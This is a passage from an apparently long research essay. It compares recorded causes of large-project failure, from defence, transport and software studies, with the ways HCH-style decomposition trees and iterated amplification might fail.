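# Which causes of human project failure would carry over to HCH-style decomposition trees

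## HCH trees, human projects, and what counts as failure in each

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. A person answers a hard question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy has the same help. This forms a decomposition tree, in which workers split a question into subquestions, answer those separately and recombine the answers level by level. Alignment researchers are interested in HCH because such a tree might answer questions that no single person could, while one person's judgment still guides every step. It also gives them a target for training AI systems.

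An HCH tree looks a lot like a very large organisation, and the big projects of such organisations often run late, cost more than planned or deliver less than promised. Some people read that record as evidence against HCH, but whether they are right depends on why the projects failed. A bridge that went over budget because a contractor lied to win the bid is poor evidence about a tree with no contractors in it. The worry is harder to dismiss if the overrun happened because two design teams each assumed that the other had checked the foundations.

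### One question, followed down the tree

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) defines HCH through a character, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

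Some vocabulary helps here. A node is one worker handling one question. Its parent asked the question, and its children answer its subquestions.

Suppose Hugh, at the top of the tree, is asked whether n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. (For n = 2 it equals 30, and for n = 3 it equals 240.) He notices that 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, and that a number is divisible by 30 exactly when it is divisible by 2, 3 and 5, so he sends out three questions, one for each factor.

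| Node | Question it receives | What it asks its children | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Is n⁵ − n divisible by 30 for every whole number n? | The same question for 2, for 3 and for 5 | Yes |
| A | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 2? | Nothing: n⁵ and n are both odd or both even | Yes |
| B | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 3? | Whether it is enough to check the remainders 0, 1 and 2, then each of those cases | Yes |
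| C | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 5? | Whether it is enough to check the remainders 0 to 4, then each of those cases | Yes |
| One child of C | What remainder does 3⁵ − 3 leave on division by 5? | Nothing: 243 − 3 = 240 | 0 |

That makes fourteen nodes on three levels. The copy of Hugh who works out 3⁵ − 3 doesn't know that anyone cares about the number 30, and doesn't need to. B and C each have a child establishing that only remainders matter. Both children do the same reasoning, but neither B nor C can find out that the other has also asked for it. Vaniver, a commenter under Christiano's post who broke a mathematical conjecture into a tree of lemmas in the same way, remarked that a tree could end up proving one lemma thousands of times in different branches.

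Only Hugh, at the top node, knows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the question had been whether 60 always divides n⁵ − n, and he had carelessly split it into 6 and 10 because 6 × 10 = 60. Both children would correctly report that their number always divides n⁵ − n. The tree would still fail when Hugh combined their answers and returned "yes", because n = 2 gives 30, which is not divisible by 60.

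The splitting also has to stop somewhere. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how it would stop if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, since a perfect copy would do the same. Vaniver answered that some strategies don't work. If Hugh passes on each question unchanged, he builds an infinite tower that never does anything, so he has to answer what he can and pass down only parts of the rest. Kennaway stated the condition more precisely, saying that the subquestions must be smaller than the original in some well-ordered sense. Without this condition, the definition may not determine a single answer. If the machine says "7" and Hugh repeats "7", the machine has imitated Hugh perfectly, but it would have done so equally well with "8". Christiano agreed that in such cases the definition picks out a whole class of solutions, and that if some of them are bad, someone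 has to rule them out.

### Weak and strong HCH

The tree above is an example of weak HCH. A parent sends a child one question as text, the child sends back one answer as text, and they have no further contact. If the answer puzzles the parent, the parent can only write a new question for a new copy, who knows nothing about the earlier exchange.

Strong HCH allows more communication than weak HCH in two ways. First, parent and child can keep exchanging messages, so the child can ask what the parent meant and the parent can follow up. Second, messages can contain pointers, which are short labels for material held elsewhere. A parent who wants help with a thousand-page manual can't paste it into a question that a child has fifteen minutes to read, but can pass a pointer that lets the child open the pages it needs. On a common reading, nodes in strong HCH can also write to one another and to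 a shared store. People use "HCH" for both the weak and strong versions, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

Complexity theory gives one measure of the gap. The post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* replaces Hugh with a polynomial-time algorithm, roughly a worker who never makes mistakes but can only handle tasks of moderate length. It proves that even with such workers, weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. The tree simulates the computer without any node holding its whole memory. A node asked what the machine is doing at step i answers by asking three questions about step i − 1: what state the machine is in and which symbol it is reading, which symbol is to the left, and which symbol is to the right. Even a step number in the trillions is short when written in digits, so every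 message stays short. Strong HCH can solve still more, including every yes-or-no problem that some program settles in finite time, because a node can pass on the machine's entire memory by pointer.

This result concerns what the arrangement could do with perfect workers, so it has no bearing on how often Hugh makes mistakes. It does show how much work separate branches duplicate. Each question about one step leads to new questions about the step before, and no branch can look up another's answers, so the number of nodes at least doubles with every step. Simulating a hundred steps takes more than 10³⁰ nodes, though only about ten thousand of their questions are different.

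### Amplification, distillation, and three versions of the tree

Nobody can run a tree of that size, and the main proposal for getting its benefits anyway alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification lets a model answer a question with help from copies of itself. Someone or something splits the question, gives the parts to the copies and combines their answers. This is slow, but the result should be better than the model's own first attempt. Distillation then trains a new model to give those better answers directly, and that model is used in the next round of amplification. If all goes well, each round lets the model answer quickly what would otherwise have taken another level of the tree. Rafael Harth, commenting under Christiano's post, described this as a sequence that starts with an algorithm's learned prediction of what the human would say, with each later predictor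 trained on the output of the stage before. Reaching the limit of the sequence would take infinitely many training runs, so any system actually built is an approximation.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification as a training method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, and found that it could learn complex behaviours in algorithmic environments. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described these as "simple toy algorithmic domains" and said the idea was at a very early stage. Such tests help show whether the training loop runs, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a person can usefully split an open-ended question, which is where the comparison with human projects matters.

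A good deal of disagreement about HCH comes from people having different trees in mind, so it is worth keeping three versions apart.

Ideal HCH is the thought experiment itself, with exact copies and no limit on their number. Harth pointed out that it is a family of setups that vary in which human is copied and how long each copy has to think, and that it requires time to freeze for a node while its children work, so no copy ever waits. The time per node may still be short. An infinite number of Hughs with an hour each counts as ideal HCH.

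A bounded tree is one that somebody could run, with a limited number of nodes and limited time and text for each. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that built software and experiments around the idea, gives a small example. A worker has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies, who also have 15 minutes of subjective time each. One layer of helpers does about 25 hours of work. If each helper has 100 helpers of its own, the tree has 10,101 nodes and does about 2,500 hours of work, a bit more than a working year. A third layer brings the total to about 125 working years.

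Another commenter under Christiano's post, cousin_it, asked what the hardest problem is that a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per node and a day for each person. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes and would take three million person-years. Christiano guessed that it could go "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if pointers were allowed, but added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Neither view was based on an experiment.

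Unlike ideal HCH, bounded trees also need at least some management, in the form of scheduling. Ought (2018) noted in a progress update that any application of this kind has to decide which workspace gets attention next, and that the most natural long-run solution is to have the question-answering system itself make that decision.

A trained tree is a decomposition tree whose nodes are trained AI models, rather than copies of a person as in the other two versions. It needn't involve distillation. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* teaches programmers to build small trained trees by calling a language model such as GPT-3 recursively on subquestions. In a trained tree, we can no longer stipulate that each node is Hugh. The nodes' knowledge, their goals and the faithfulness of their reports all depend on what training rewarded. Christiano thought that practical variants of HCH clearly could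 not be more capable than the underlying learning algorithm, but that it was unclear whether they would match it or continue to reflect the human's judgment.

### How a tree differs from a human project

Several of the differences are in the tree's favour, most plainly in ideal HCH.

- Every node has one person's values. A railway brings together a ministry, a treasury, contractors, unions and the people whose houses are in the way, and they want different things.
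- There are no careers and no contracts. A node exists for the length of one question, so it has no promotion to protect and no claim for extra payment to prepare. Ought's thought experiment stipulates helpers who are as motivated as the person asking.
- Labour is cheap, and in ideal HCH it is free. If Hugh doubts an answer he can put the same question to fifty copies with fifty different hints about how to approach it, which no construction manager can do with a tunnel.
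- The question stays fixed. No election or change of sponsor turns the hospital into a hospital with a research wing halfway through.

The remaining differences cut the other way, and comparisons of HCH with a company minus the office politics tend to leave them out.

- Working times are short. An engineer may have spent ten years with a system before making a decision about it, and a node may have fifteen minutes.
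- Nodes share no memory. They share everything Hugh knew at the start, which is a lot, but whatever one node learns on the job stays with that node unless it goes into an answer. Pointers repair some of this in strong HCH.
- In weak HCH siblings cannot talk. Two engineers who suspect that their parts won't fit can walk down a corridor. B and C in the example above have no corridor, and neither knows that the other exists.

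The question is fixed at the top of the tree, but much less so further down. A parent often learns from the first answer that its second question was the wrong one. It can ask a better one, but in weak HCH the new question goes to a new copy, and any work on the old question is lost. So requirements do change inside a tree, though not because of anyone's interests.

### What failure means in a tree

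Reports on human projects count at least three things as failure: the project cost more or took longer than planned, it finished but didn't bring the benefits that justified it, or somebody cancelled it. Some of these apply to an HCH tree much better than others.

The equivalent of a cost overrun in an HCH tree is using more nodes than budgeted, but ideal HCH has no node budget. A tree that needs three times as many copies as Hugh expected and then returns the right answer has succeeded, whereas an auditor would count a bridge that cost three times its estimate as a failure, even if it worked. Late delivery isn't a failure in ideal HCH either, because no time passes for a node while it waits for an answer. A record made up mostly of overruns would therefore be weak evidence against HCH, however long it was. The sceptic needs a record of projects that didn't work once built.

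Some cost overruns are still relevant to trees, though. Projects often go over budget because parts didn't fit, someone noticed, and the project paid to remake them. The underlying failure is the mismatch, which can also occur in a tree. Free labour makes it easy to redo the work, but a node still has to notice the mismatch, and in the example with 60 no node noticed anything. An overrun caused by higher wages can therefore be ignored, but one caused by rework points to an error that a tree might make and fail to catch.

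Overruns matter again in a bounded tree, and their size differs from that in human projects because the number of nodes multiplies with each level. Slightly underestimating the depth a task needs can therefore cause a large overrun. With ten children per node, a task that needs one more level throughout uses about ten times as many nodes. If only one of the top node's ten branches needs the extra level, the total still nearly doubles. When the nodes run out, either the scheduler stops work and the parents answer with what they have, or the question goes unanswered. An overrun in a bounded tree thus leads to a worse answer or no answer, and should count as evidence to that extent.

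A project that fails to deliver its intended benefit corresponds to a tree that returns a wrong or useless answer. The correspondence is almost exact in all three versions. An airport that opens on time but can't handle luggage is like a tree that returns a confident, well-organised but false answer. Such an answer is unacceptable however many nodes the tree has, so the projects most worth examining are those that delivered something defective.

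The HCH counterpart of a cancelled project is a tree that returns no answer. Most of the reasons sponsors cancel projects don't apply to ideal HCH, where nobody pays for the work or loses patience. A tree can still return no answer if every node passes the question on and none does any work, as in Vaniver's tower, or, more commonly, if a child reports that it could make no progress. An honest report of that kind is the mildest failure on the list, because the person at the top knows that they don't have an answer. A bounded tree can also return no answer because it runs out of budget.

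### A test for sorting the causes

Once we have defined failure for HCH trees, we can identify what each recorded cause of human project failure requires and ask whether the tree supplies it. We classify the cause as removed if no version of HCH supplies it, and as kept if every version does. Otherwise the verdict depends on the version, and we have to specify which one we mean.

The first step takes the most work because the usual names for causes are too coarse. "Poor communication" covers both a manager who hides bad news to protect a bonus and one who doesn't know that anyone needs the news. The first is an incentive cause, which operates only because participants want different things. The second is a coordination cause, which can operate even when everyone wants the same thing. Ideal HCH has no bonuses, but many of its nodes don't know what their siblings need. There is dispute over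 how many of the recorded failures have each kind of cause, and so over how much shared values would help.

Staff turnover shows why a cause should be judged by how it does damage, not just by its name. Turnover harms a project because knowledge that only one worker holds is lost when that worker leaves. Copies of Hugh don't resign, but weak HCH loses knowledge in the same way at every node, every fifteen minutes. Strong HCH loses less, because a parent can go back to the same child. Whether turnover carries over therefore depends on the version of HCH.

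The test shows whether a cause can operate in a tree, but not how often it would. A difference between trees and human projects that removes one cause of failure may also remove the remedy humans use against another. Contracts, for example, cause disputes, but they also force two firms to write down what each will deliver to the other. Because the test starts from causes that investigators found in human projects, it also cannot identify failures that require a thousand identical workers, which no human project has had.

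## What investigators record as the causes of failed projects

The best-known figures on how often big projects fail come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer who has collected the outcomes of more than 16,000 big projects. Presenting their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent do both and also deliver the expected benefits. The projects come from 136 countries and go back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business.

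The 99.5 percent failure rate depends heavily on a strict definition of success, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against anything that resembles a big project. A project fails if it misses any of the three targets, even narrowly. A tunnel that costs one percent more than planned counts as a failure, as do the Montreal Olympics, which went 720 percent over budget.

A sceptic about HCH needs to know how many projects fell short on benefits, regardless of cost, but the three published rates barely narrow this down. At those rates, 85 of every 1,000 projects were on budget and on time, and only 5 of those 85 delivered their benefits, so at least 80 fell short. The other 915 were late, over budget or both, and any number of them may have delivered all their promised benefits. The share of projects that fell short on benefits could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 99.5 percent.

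In *Megaprojects*, an earlier article for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg estimated more directly that about one megaproject in ten delivers the promised benefits, one in ten is on budget and one in ten is on schedule, so about one in a thousand succeeds at all three. Multiplying the rates assumes that the three outcomes are independent, which is hard to believe because delays cost money. The gap between this one-in-ten rate for staying on budget and the book's 48 percent suggests that such rates depend heavily on which projects are sampled.

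Even if nine in ten megaprojects do fall short on benefits, most of them may have delivered something that works. Gardner explained to Mind Tools (2023) that benefits are things like passengers moved or people attending conferences. *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* describes the same measure as mostly a comparison between the cost and demand that planners forecast when they decided to build and the cost and demand that followed. A metro line with half the expected passengers may run well even though the forecast was wrong. The nearest equivalent in HCH is a tree that correctly answers a question few people turn out to care about.

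Some critics also reject the data. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes the researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who call Flyvbjerg's earlier sample of transport projects statistically unrepresentative, the data unreliable and the starting point for measuring overruns ambiguous. The starting point can change the result a lot. Suppose a government approves a hospital at 100 million, signs contracts for 150 million after architects have drawn it in detail, and finally pays 160 million. The overrun is 60 percent measured from the approval and about 7 percent measured from the contracts. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build. That is defensible because people relied on that figure when they decided, but it also counts any extra costs the planners discovered during design as part of the overrun.

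### The Standish figures for software

The most famous figures on software project failure come from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a research firm. In it, 16 percent of projects were successful, 31 percent were cancelled and 53 percent were "challenged", meaning late, over budget or short of features. The report also gave an average cost overrun of 189 percent. *How large are software cost overruns?* (Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold, 2006) compared that overrun with other surveys and concluded that it was probably much too high for typical projects of the 1990s.

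Critics suspected that the Standish Group's sample was biased. A column in Communications of the ACM repeats a sentence they found in the original report, in which Standish says it contacted IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If that is how Standish collected its cases, a high share of failures among them shows very little about how often projects fail. The column adds that researchers had asked Standish about its methods without success. The Standish Group's *Chaos Manifesto* (2011) later described a collection of more than 80,000 completed projects and eight kinds of instrument, but a sample that large can still be as biased as a small one.

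*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied the CHAOS definitions of success to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures didn't reflect how those projects had gone. Success under these definitions is measured against a project's own estimates, and only errors in one direction count against it, so a company that doubles all its estimates will score very well. The CHAOS figures are therefore not worth using as a base rate for HCH or anything else.

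### The Pentagon's root-cause office

To work out which causes would operate among copies, we need studies that assign causes to failures as well as failure rates. Some of the most detailed cover US weapons programmes, because the law requires them. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a programme commits a "critical breach" when its cost per unit rises at least 25 percent above its current baseline or 50 percent above its original one. The law then presumes the programme terminated unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it (Congressional Research Service, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*). If the programme survives, Congress must generally receive a written account of the root cause.

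A Pentagon office called Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses (PARCA) investigates why defence programmes fail. Its director, Bliss (2017), tallied its findings for 20 programmes between 2010 and 2016 in *Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses*. PARCA had examined five of them at its own or other officials' discretion. The most common root cause was poor performance by the people managing the programme, in 10 cases, followed by unrealistic baseline estimates of cost or schedule, in 6.

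According to Bliss, cost and schedule estimates generally went wrong because a major assumption was false, even though the estimating method was fine. He calls the most important of these framing assumptions. A programme has only a few, its expected cost and schedule depend on them, and no workaround helps much if they fail. In his example, the planners of a military aircraft capable of vertical lift assume that the design is mature because the prototype is close to what the factory will build. They therefore expect that production can start while development continues, which shortens the schedule. They also expect that the weight is already known and won't increase as it usually does in tactical aircraft, and that engineers can concentrate on making the aircraft cheaper. Cost estimators take all this as given, so if the design isn't mature, their results are wrong even when their calculations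 are correct.

The officials who make such assumptions and the estimators who work from them belong to different communities, though Bliss thinks that estimators can and should object. A decomposition tree has a similar division of labour at every level. If Hugh writes a subquestion that takes something false for granted, his child can answer it flawlessly and still return a worthless answer. Asking fifty copies doesn't help if all fifty get the same assumption. A child can say in its answer that the premise looks doubtful, but it needs a reason to doubt it and may have only the question to go on. A false assumption does the same damage further down whether or not planners adopted it honestly.

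"Poor management" is a bundle. PARCA found problems of three quite different sorts under that heading:

- Systems engineering, which is the work of turning requirements into parts that function together. Here PARCA saw ambiguities when people merged several requirements documents, mistakes in allocating requirements, badly managed interfaces, and trouble with properties such as weight and reliability, which belong to the whole system and to no single part.
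- Contracts that rewarded the wrong thing.
- Organisations that didn't notice trouble or didn't respond to it.

Contract incentives are an incentive cause, and ideal HCH has nothing like them. The systems engineering problems are nearly all coordination causes. The last item could be an incentive or a coordination cause, since a manager may fail to see a problem or may prefer not to see it. Bliss gives no breakdown of the ten cases, although that would be the most useful figure here.

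Some indirect evidence suggests that incentives don't explain every failure. Bliss (2012), in *Observations from AT&L/PARCA's Root Cause Analyses*, noted that organisational problems found at a programme's first breach were often still there at its second. His examples include a contractor that hadn't used its own team's expertise effectively and a programme office assessed as "Strong in process but weak in integration". Both problems can occur without anyone wanting the wrong thing. Bliss also links the two largest categories. Once a programme has adopted a false framing assumption, evidence against it accumulates, and how much the cost grows depends on how promptly managers recognise the problem and how well they respond. A single failure can therefore begin as an unrealistic estimate and continue as poor management.

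### Dividing up the money

Counting how many programmes each cause affected gives a small cause the same weight as a large one. Some studies avoid this by dividing the cost growth among its causes. RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* attributed more than two-thirds of the growth in 35 mature weapons programmes to government decisions, mainly about quantities, requirements and schedules. *A Quantitative Analysis of Factors Affecting Weapon System Cost Growth* (Parnell, 1994) attributed 69.4 percent of the growth in nine weapon systems to decisions and 30.6 percent to mistakes in the estimates.

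Some of these decisions may be a sponsor changing its mind, but a decision can also be a reaction to something that has already gone wrong. If the first units turn out too expensive, the buyer may spread the purchases over more years, which raises the unit cost further and looks like a decision about the schedule. In Parnell's data, most of the decision-related growth was schedule slippage. He could attribute some of it to changes in design and performance requirements, but the rest remained unexplained. It is therefore unclear whether the full two-thirds of the problem would disappear in an HCH tree, which has one question and no sponsor to change its mind.

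The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that carried out many of PARCA's investigations, tried to separate the two kinds of decision. *Decisions Made During Program Execution as a Root Cause of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (McNicol, 2012) reviewed four programmes in detail. The figures below are regrouped from its itemised figures and show percentage points of unit cost growth.

| Programme | Flaws in the original plan | Later decisions forced by the programme's own problems | Later decisions made for outside reasons | Unclassified | Total |
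|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Minehunting System | 14 | 30 | 35 | 6 | 85 |
| Global Hawk drone | 21.5 | 0 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 47.1 |
| Chemical weapons disposal | 21.9 | 0 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 41.6 |
| F-35 fighter | 20 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 57 |

Decisions made for outside reasons account for about 41 percent of the growth in the minehunting programme and 5 percent in the F-35. Four programmes are too few to estimate an average, and a few of the chemical weapons items may belong in another category. But the share is well below two-thirds in all four, so it would be wrong to deduct RAND's whole "decisions" share as if a tree would avoid all of that growth.

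Some of the cost growth wasn't failure. About half of the growth in Global Hawk's outside column went to extra spare parts, which the Air Force needed because it was flying the aircraft more than planned. Some of the growth under "flaws in the original plan" is also irrelevant to HCH, because a tree doesn't buy materials. For the F-35, 14 of the 20 points came from using the wrong rates to project price increases, and only 6 from underestimating the aircraft's weight.

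Another IDA study, *Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (Diehl, Gould and Lo), surveyed 14 of the root-cause analyses from 2010 and 2011. The most commonly reported causes were unrealistic schedules, evolving requirements, inadequate government management and quantity changes made for outside reasons. Almost half of the analyses reported inadequate government management as a significant cause, similar to the 10 out of 20 in PARCA's later tally. The two counts share many programmes, so this isn't independent confirmation.

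### Ordinary software projects

Cerpa and Verner's *Why Did Your Project Fail?* (2009) used an 88-question survey to study 70 software projects in the United States, Australia and Chile that their developers considered failures. Most had fewer than ten developers. The work was underestimated in 81 percent of the projects, and in 73 percent the delivery date was set without adequate information about the requirements. The other leading complaints were that the delivery date had affected the development process, that nobody reassessed risks during the project, and that staff weren't rewarded for long hours.

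Underestimates and unclear requirements are thus the most common factors even when small teams fail. This is some evidence against the view that projects fail mainly because large organisations are full of rival interests, although a ten-person team still has a boss, a customer and a deadline set by someone else. The survey also has a serious limit, because it reports how common each factor was only for failed projects. Most successful projects may have been underestimated too.

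The comparison between in-house and outsourced projects bears more directly on HCH. Outsourced projects had significantly better requirements when the delivery date was set, and they treated their staff better, but they were worse at managing risks and controlling changes. This is weak evidence, since only 21 projects were outsourced, but it fits the idea that contracts make people write down what they want. Copies of Hugh have no contract pushing them to do this, and each may assume that another copy will know what he means.

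### Why the codes are unreliable

All these studies sort a complicated history into a few categories. Bliss lists telling root causes from symptoms as PARCA's main challenge, and the minehunting system shows how hard that is. Production stopped for five years because an immature design had made the first units unreliable. Schedule pressure and a shortage of personnel had led to poor contract planning, and the Navy had ordered the first lot without adequately reviewing the contractor's drawings. It then ordered further lots even though tests had shown the reliability problem. Depending on how far back they look, an investigator could record a technical cause (the design), poor management (the ordering) or something from outside the programme (the staff shortage). IDA chose management, and connected only the immature design directly to the extra cost.

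Different investigators also code the same programme differently. *Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, a RAND study by Blickstein, Boito and colleagues (2011), examined a destroyer, a helicopter, a communications satellite and the F-35, and listed inadequate or unstable funding as a root cause in all four. PARCA's tally includes the same four programmes, but its count for funding is zero. The difference need not reflect a factual error, because the RAND study listed many contributing causes, while PARCA counts a cause only if it is, in Bliss's words, "true AND relevant". PARCA is stricter still about quantity changes, which it counts only if the reason for the change was outside the control of the officials running the acquisition and the programme would not have breached without the change. About half the quantity changes it examined had reasons within those officials' control.

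Investigators sometimes fail to establish a cause. A redesign contributed 26 of the F-35's 57 points of cost growth, the largest single item. RAND partly blamed an overly optimistic baseline, while IDA thought government actions mattered significantly more than the contractor's execution. McNicol found that the two studies' conclusions differed but did not directly contradict each other, and judged that neither study gave a clear and compelling account of why the redesign happened.

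We can't infer what removing one cause would do, even from a correct list of causes. In Cerpa and Verner's survey, 76 percent of the failed projects had both of the two most common factors and 23 percent had all of the six most common. The survey can't establish which factors caused the others. A team may get poor requirements because it lacks the staff to work them out, or lack staff because somebody set the date before knowing the requirements. If we simply subtract any one column of the table above from Global Hawk's 47.1 points of growth, at least 25.6 remain. That is over the 25 percent threshold for a critical breach, so the programme would still have counted as a failure.

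Investigators have interests too, and their reports probably understate whatever would embarrass the people who commission them or answer their questions, though it's hard to say by how much. PARCA doesn't run any programmes, which helps, but it belongs to a department that may want to keep a programme that would be cancelled by default under the law. RAND had to finish its work within a 60-day review, relied on data the government already held, and often worked under the direction of Defense Department offices. In software, Cerpa and Verner met project managers who insisted that their projects were successes even though none of the benefits had appeared. Developers on the same projects were much more likely to call them failures.

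### A first sort

The table sorts the recorded causes by what each needs to operate, subject to the warnings above. The counts are PARCA's, out of 20 programmes, some of which have more than one cause. The last two rows come from the other studies because PARCA has no separate category for them. "Mixed" means that the heading covers causes that differ in whether they would carry over to a tree.

| Recorded cause | Count | First sort | Does a tree supply it? |
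|---|---|---|---|
| Poor management performance | 10 | Mixed: incentives, coordination, slow response | The coordination part, yes |
| Unrealistic cost or schedule estimates | 6 | Mixed: misrepresentation, false assumptions, price forecasts | False assumptions, yes; price forecasts, no |
| Changes in quantity | 4 | Outside | No |
| Unanticipated design, manufacturing or integration issues | 3 | Mostly coordination, partly the difficulty of the task | Yes, except for manufacturing |
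| Unrealistic performance expectations | 2 | Mixed: overselling, honest misjudgement | Honest misjudgement, yes |
| Immature technology, or too much manufacturing or integration risk | 2 | Mixed: risks taken to win approval, risks nobody saw | Unseen integration risk, yes |
| Inadequate or unstable funding | 0 | Outside | Only in bounded and trained trees |
| Other causes present from the start | 2 | Unsorted | Unclear |
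| Other causes arising later | 4 | Unsorted | Unclear |
| Changed or unclear requirements | – | Mixed: new demands, discovery, ambiguity | Discovery and ambiguity, in altered form |
| Too few staff, overwork, turnover | – | Mostly outside | Depends on the version |

PARCA's counts add up to 33, and 20 of those are in rows marked "mixed". The tallies don't show how many of those 20 come from conflicting interests, so they can't establish whether most project failures do.

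### Causes that come from outside

The causes that reach a project from outside are easier to settle.

A change in quantity can raise the cost of each unit because accountants spread fixed costs over all the units bought. If developing a ship costs 10 billion and building each one costs another billion, ten ships cost 2 billion apiece. If the navy decides to buy only three, each costs about 4.3 billion, although no engineer has made a mistake. This cause doesn't carry over to any version of HCH, because it requires a product bought in multiple units and a tree produces one answer. Inflation and rising component costs, which Blickstein and colleagues listed for all four programmes they studied, don't carry over either.

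Funding is unstable when a sponsor can withdraw money partway through a project. Ideal HCH has no budget to cut. A bounded tree does have a budget, and fixing it in advance would remove most of the instability, though the budget could still be too small from the start. The scheduler can also reintroduce the problem. If one branch uses far more nodes than expected, the others may get fewer, which looks exactly like a funding cut to a node in one of those branches. The severity depends on how skewed the overruns are. In Flyvbjerg's data, 18 percent of IT projects cost over 50 percent more than planned, and strategy+business gives an average overrun of 447 percent for that group. If the branches of a tree overran in a similar way, a few of them would use most of the reserve.

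Staffing problems mostly come from labour that is scarce or unhappy, and ideal HCH has neither problem. A bounded tree can run short of nodes, but that is the budget problem again. Late hiring is harder to dismiss. Cerpa and Verner found it still common in failed projects, and they cite Fred Brooks's 1975 rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the work before they can contribute, usually from someone who would otherwise be doing it. Every node in a tree is a newcomer, so extra copies help only if the parent can explain the task within its own limited time and text.

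Changes in requirements are hard to classify. Sometimes requirements change because the world does, as when a new threat appears or the army revises its doctrine. A tree's requirements can't change this way because its question is fixed. If the tree is slow, its answer may be out of date by the time it arrives, but that makes the answer less relevant and doesn't change the requirements.

In other cases the client discovers what was needed only after work has begun. Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe a couple, David and Deborah, who hired an architect to draw up detailed plans for a new kitchen. Once work started, the couple kept adding jobs that they thought they might as well do now, until the builders had torn up the whole apartment. The renovation took far longer and cost far more than if the couple had planned to gut the apartment from the beginning. Flyvbjerg and Gardner conclude that the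 couple should have started by asking why they wanted the project.

Suppose David and Deborah had asked an HCH tree to plan their kitchen. Because the question stays fixed, the tree would return an excellent kitchen plan without any scope changes. It would still be the wrong plan, since they wanted a different apartment. In the real renovation, they discovered this halfway through, and it led to a large overrun. The tree would avoid the overrun only because the mistake would go undiscovered. Overruns don't matter for ideal HCH, so avoiding one doesn't make up for getting the wrong plan.

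We don't know how much of the recorded growth in requirements is discovery of this kind. The share looks substantial in Cerpa and Verner's survey, which found that customers hadn't spent enough time with developers to define what they needed. Cerpa and Verner weren't surprised that the scope then changed. Changes in military doctrine look more like changes in outside circumstances. The studies generally count both as requirements growth, so someone who deducts the whole category from the failure rate because "the question is fixed" also deducts the cases where people were correcting their first account of what they needed.

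A tree can recover some of this. Hugh, at the top, can spend his first few subquestions on what the person asking really wants, and with unlimited copies he can do this thoroughly. He can also answer that the question seems misguided. But within a single HCH question, he can show unfinished work only to more copies of himself. Pixar, the animation studio, assembles rough storyboards into a video, shows it to an audience and revises the film, many times over, and Flyvbjerg and Gardner credit this habit with part of its success. The person outside the tree can read the answer and ask a better question, which is easy in the ideal case, but they will know to do so only if something in the answer reveals that the first question was wrong.

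## Estimates that are too low: deceit, optimism and selection

Unrealistic estimates were the second most common root cause in PARCA's tally, and Bliss blamed most of them on assumptions that turned out to be false. That doesn't explain why the false assumptions so often make estimates too low. If a city approves a tram line at 100 million and ends up paying 130 million, its planners may have lied to get the line approved, or they may have been too hopeful and believed their own figure. Or they may have been honest and level-headed, and the city picked this line over several others because its estimate happened to be too low. The final accounts look the same in all three cases. For HCH the cases differ a lot, because copies of Hugh mostly lack a motive to lie, but they share whatever optimism Hugh has, and any sensible parent may pick the approach with the lowest estimate.

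### What a tree uses estimates for

In ideal HCH, nobody needs to know how much work a question will take. If Hugh can think of six approaches, he can try all six and compare the answers.

A bounded tree has to allocate its nodes before anyone in it knows how many the work requires. Suppose a parent has 1,000 nodes and sees two ways to answer its question, one estimated at 400 nodes and the other at 700. It chooses the first, which turns out to need 1,200. The nodes run out and the parent returns a poor answer or none, although the second approach might have worked. The underestimate does harm here because it changes how the parent uses its nodes. It would have done no harm if the parent had had 5,000 nodes and nothing else had needed them.

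Parents also estimate how good an answer is. When fifty copies each propose an answer, the parent has to judge which is most likely to be right, and may overrate the one chosen, just as a cost estimate can be too low. Ideal HCH has this problem too, because Hugh still has to decide which answer to believe even when labour is free.

### Low figures that win approval

The best-known argument that planners lie about costs comes from transport. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated with actual construction costs for 258 projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28 percent. The average was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

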